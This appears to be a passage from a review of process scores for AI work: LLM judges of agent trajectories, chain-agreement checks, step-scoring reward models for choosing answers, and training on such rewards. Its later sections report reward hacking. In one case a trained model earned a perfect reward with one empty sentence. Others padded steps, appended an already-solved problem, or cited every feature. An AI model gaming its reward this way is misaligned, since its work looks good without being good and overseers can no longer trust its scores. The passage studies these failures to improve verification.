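When Yan and colleagues told the 32B judge the visible outcome, the AUC of its score rose by 0.103, to 0.831. The score's incremental value rose only from 0.050 to 0.056, because the baseline already included the outcome. A judge that knows the outcome can therefore produce a process score with a high AUC mainly by reflecting that outcome, without assessing the work much better.

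Showing the judge the real fix changed its AUC by only 0.016, with an interval that includes zero. This is surprising because the fix could reveal whether the test would pass. Hiding all tool output also made little difference to the 32B judge, though it made the 14B judge worse.

The judge may not have been assessing the process at all. The record it read included the submitted test, and the most useful of its five ratings was for how specific that test was to the bug. Its rating of how well the agent recovered from mistakes, which concerns the process more directly, had an AUC of 0.517 and added nothing. Kim and colleagues' TRACE, which scores efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, also added nothing on these trajectories. Two published methods that focus more on what the submitted test does added 0.053 and 0.034.

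None of the four conditions gave the judge the submitted test alone, so we can't tell how much of the 0.050 came from the rest of the trajectory. Some of it probably did, because a score based on just the first four of up to 14 actions added 0.061 to what was known at that point.

### Where a process score has room to help

The judge's score was most useful where the visible outcome was least informative. For the weakest agent, the 4B model, outcome and cost alone had an AUC of only 0.652, and the score added 0.110. For the 8B and 14B agents, the baseline AUC was already 0.862 and 0.836, and the score added 0.020 and 0.012, neither clearly different from zero.

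The same holds among the 722 trajectories with the desired visible outcome, where the score added 0.103 to cost alone (interval 0.022 to 0.209). The outcome can't distinguish between these trajectories, but 42.0% of those with above-median scores passed the hidden check, compared with 17.2% of the rest. This resembles the problem of passes reached by luck, where identical results come from work of different quality.

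An outcome-only prediction is also the same for every wrong answer, so a process measure has the most room to help when every run in a set failed. In the study, the 533 trajectories without the desired visible outcome could not pass the hidden check, because a test that doesn't fail on the buggy program can't reveal the bug. They all scored zero, and the data doesn't record which came closer to passing. The study shows that a judge can find hidden failures among apparent successes, but not whether it can rank failures by how close they came to success.

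To test that, researchers would need a later result that varies among failed runs, such as how long a developer takes to repair each one. The study's closest evidence is discouraging. Using the score to guide a single retry made almost no difference, and using it to choose among several attempts at the same task gained 0.006. The score was more useful for screening. After the evaluator discarded the worst-looking half of the runs, the remaining half contained 97.1% of the good tests when it used the score and 93.3% when it didn't, a difference of about eight tests.

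There are other reasons for caution about the main result. The agents were small open models, the largest judge had 32 billion parameters, and much stronger models are now available for both roles. Two repositories supplied 91% of the tests that passed the hidden check and two others supplied none, so the evidence that the score carries over to new repositories comes mostly from the first two. When the training data for the predictions included other tasks from the same repository, the gain fell to 0.031.

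AUCs for different agents are also hard to compare, because AUC depends on which kinds of failure are present. If half of a model's wrong answers to the shop problem contain a miscalculation and half omit the discount, as chain C does, a perfect arithmetic checker has an AUC of 0.75 against right and wrong answers. If the model is then trained until it never miscalculates, only the omitted discounts remain, and the checker's AUC drops to 0.5 even though it still checks arithmetic perfectly.

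In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) report that a score assessing only answer format became a much worse predictor of success after training. They used GSM8K and counted an answer as a success only if it was both correct and in the required format. Training raised the share of well-formatted answers from 42% to 98%, and the format score's AUC against overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The score could still pick out badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but few remained. They recommend testing such a score on the kind of failure it is meant to detect.

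### Predicting wrong answers from several chains

For question answering, a simple baseline is to sample several chains and count how many reach the same answer, since an answer that most chains agree on is more likely to be right. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the text of the chains can predict wrong answers better than this count. Its benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 cases from eight datasets and six models that are now old. Each case has five chains, and the task is to predict whether the most common answer is wrong.

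Their *process discernibility score* is

PDS = ½ × (agreement + consistency)

Agreement is the number of matching answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. To measure consistency, a natural language inference model compares every pair of chains to detect sentences in one that the other contradicts or fails to support. Each pair gets the value of its least supported sentence, and consistency is the average over all pairs. On open-ended questions, a score below 0 flags the answer as probably wrong.

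One question asked for the nationality of an actor in a film. Four chains ended in "American" and one in "Canadian", the correct answer. Agreement was 0.6, so a check that used only the count would have accepted the wrong answer. But the chains contradicted each other about who the actor was, which pulled the combined score below zero.

Across the 45 combinations of dataset and model, the score improved F1 by an average of 5.1 points over agreement alone. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. It depends on the evaluator's threshold for flagging an answer, so part of the gain may come from flagging more answers rather than ranking them better. For example, on physics questions answered by Gemini Pro, F1 rose from 65.9 to 88.4, while *AUC-PR*, a related measure that covers all thresholds, fell slightly. AUC-PR rose by about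 3 points on average, which is probably the fairer estimate of what the chains add.

Xu and colleagues also examined one set of GPT-4 answers in detail. Of the answers the count had passed, the score flagged 68 that were wrong, but also 53 that were right. In seven of those 53, the chains differed only because they used different valid methods.

The method can't measure how close a chain came to a correct derivation, because it compares the chains only with each other. Five copies of chain B would get a nearly perfect score.

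### Choosing among attempts

Developers can also use process scores to choose among a model's attempts at a problem. They submit the attempt with the best score, so for this use a correct answer only has to score highest.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared how well ten step-scoring models choose among sampled answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each problem eight times, and on average at least one attempt was right for 69.1% of the problems. Selecting with a step scorer gave accuracies between 60.0% and 60.8%, so all ten missed a similar share of the available right answers. The paper's own scorer, trained without human labels, averaged only about 48 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a scorer finds the first error, but it chose answers as well as most of the others. A scorer that finds the first error more accurately therefore isn't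 necessarily better at choosing answers.

The scorer's gain over a simple majority vote also depended on the model. When the scorer guided the search through 256 candidate solutions, it beat the vote by 6.9 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B, but the vote was already hard to beat for larger models.

Choosing from more attempts can lead to a worse choice. If one attempt in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any right answer, the chance of getting at least one such attempt is under 1% among eight attempts and 87% among 2,048. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment with this pattern. When a learned scorer made the choice, the true quality of the chosen attempts peaked at about 512 attempts and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the scorer's ratings kept rising. When the developer ran the solutions and chose by the results, quality rose steadily to 0.83.

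### Training on step scores

Training on a process score tests it more severely, because the model learns to produce whatever the score rewards. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, with a step scorer's ratings as the only reward. With one scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from style.

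The second scorer looks for the first wrong step. Trained on its ratings, the model soon got a perfect reward by writing only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the scorer had nothing to penalize. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because such a small model had little chance of solving these problems under any training. But the perfect reward is still a serious failure of the score.

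Models can also exploit scores that depend on counting steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that wrote more and more steps when the average step rating counted towards the reward, and models that reduced their solutions to a single step under a different rule. In a third case, the model failed to solve the problem and then added another problem with its solution, for which it got full marks.

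Training on step scores can also work. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 4 percentage points more from their scorer than from a reward for right final answers. A scorer of the same design trained on human labels caused training of the 7B version to collapse within 50 rounds. Their own scorer avoided this collapse with both mathematics models but not with the general Qwen2.5-7B. They don't yet know exactly why their scorer was more stable.

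In most of these studies, researchers can check the final answer exactly but not the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can check both. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that determined the decision. The program calculated exactly which features these were, so the true score could penalize both missing and irrelevant ones.

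The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Training on that score raised it to 0.871 on average, which shows that a good process measure can improve reasoning. Training only on whether the model stated the right decision left the true score at 0.714, because the model already did so nearly every time and had almost nothing to learn from.

One reward checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, and in one explanation it listed eight when only three mattered. The reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Solution distance and the progress rate also ignore unnecessary additions, so a model trained on either could learn to pad its work in the same way.

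Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested their rewards by checking how often each gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. A reward that counted only how many of the decisive features the model cited did so 13% of the time. After training on this reward, the model scored 0.974 on it, but its true score had fallen to 0.692.
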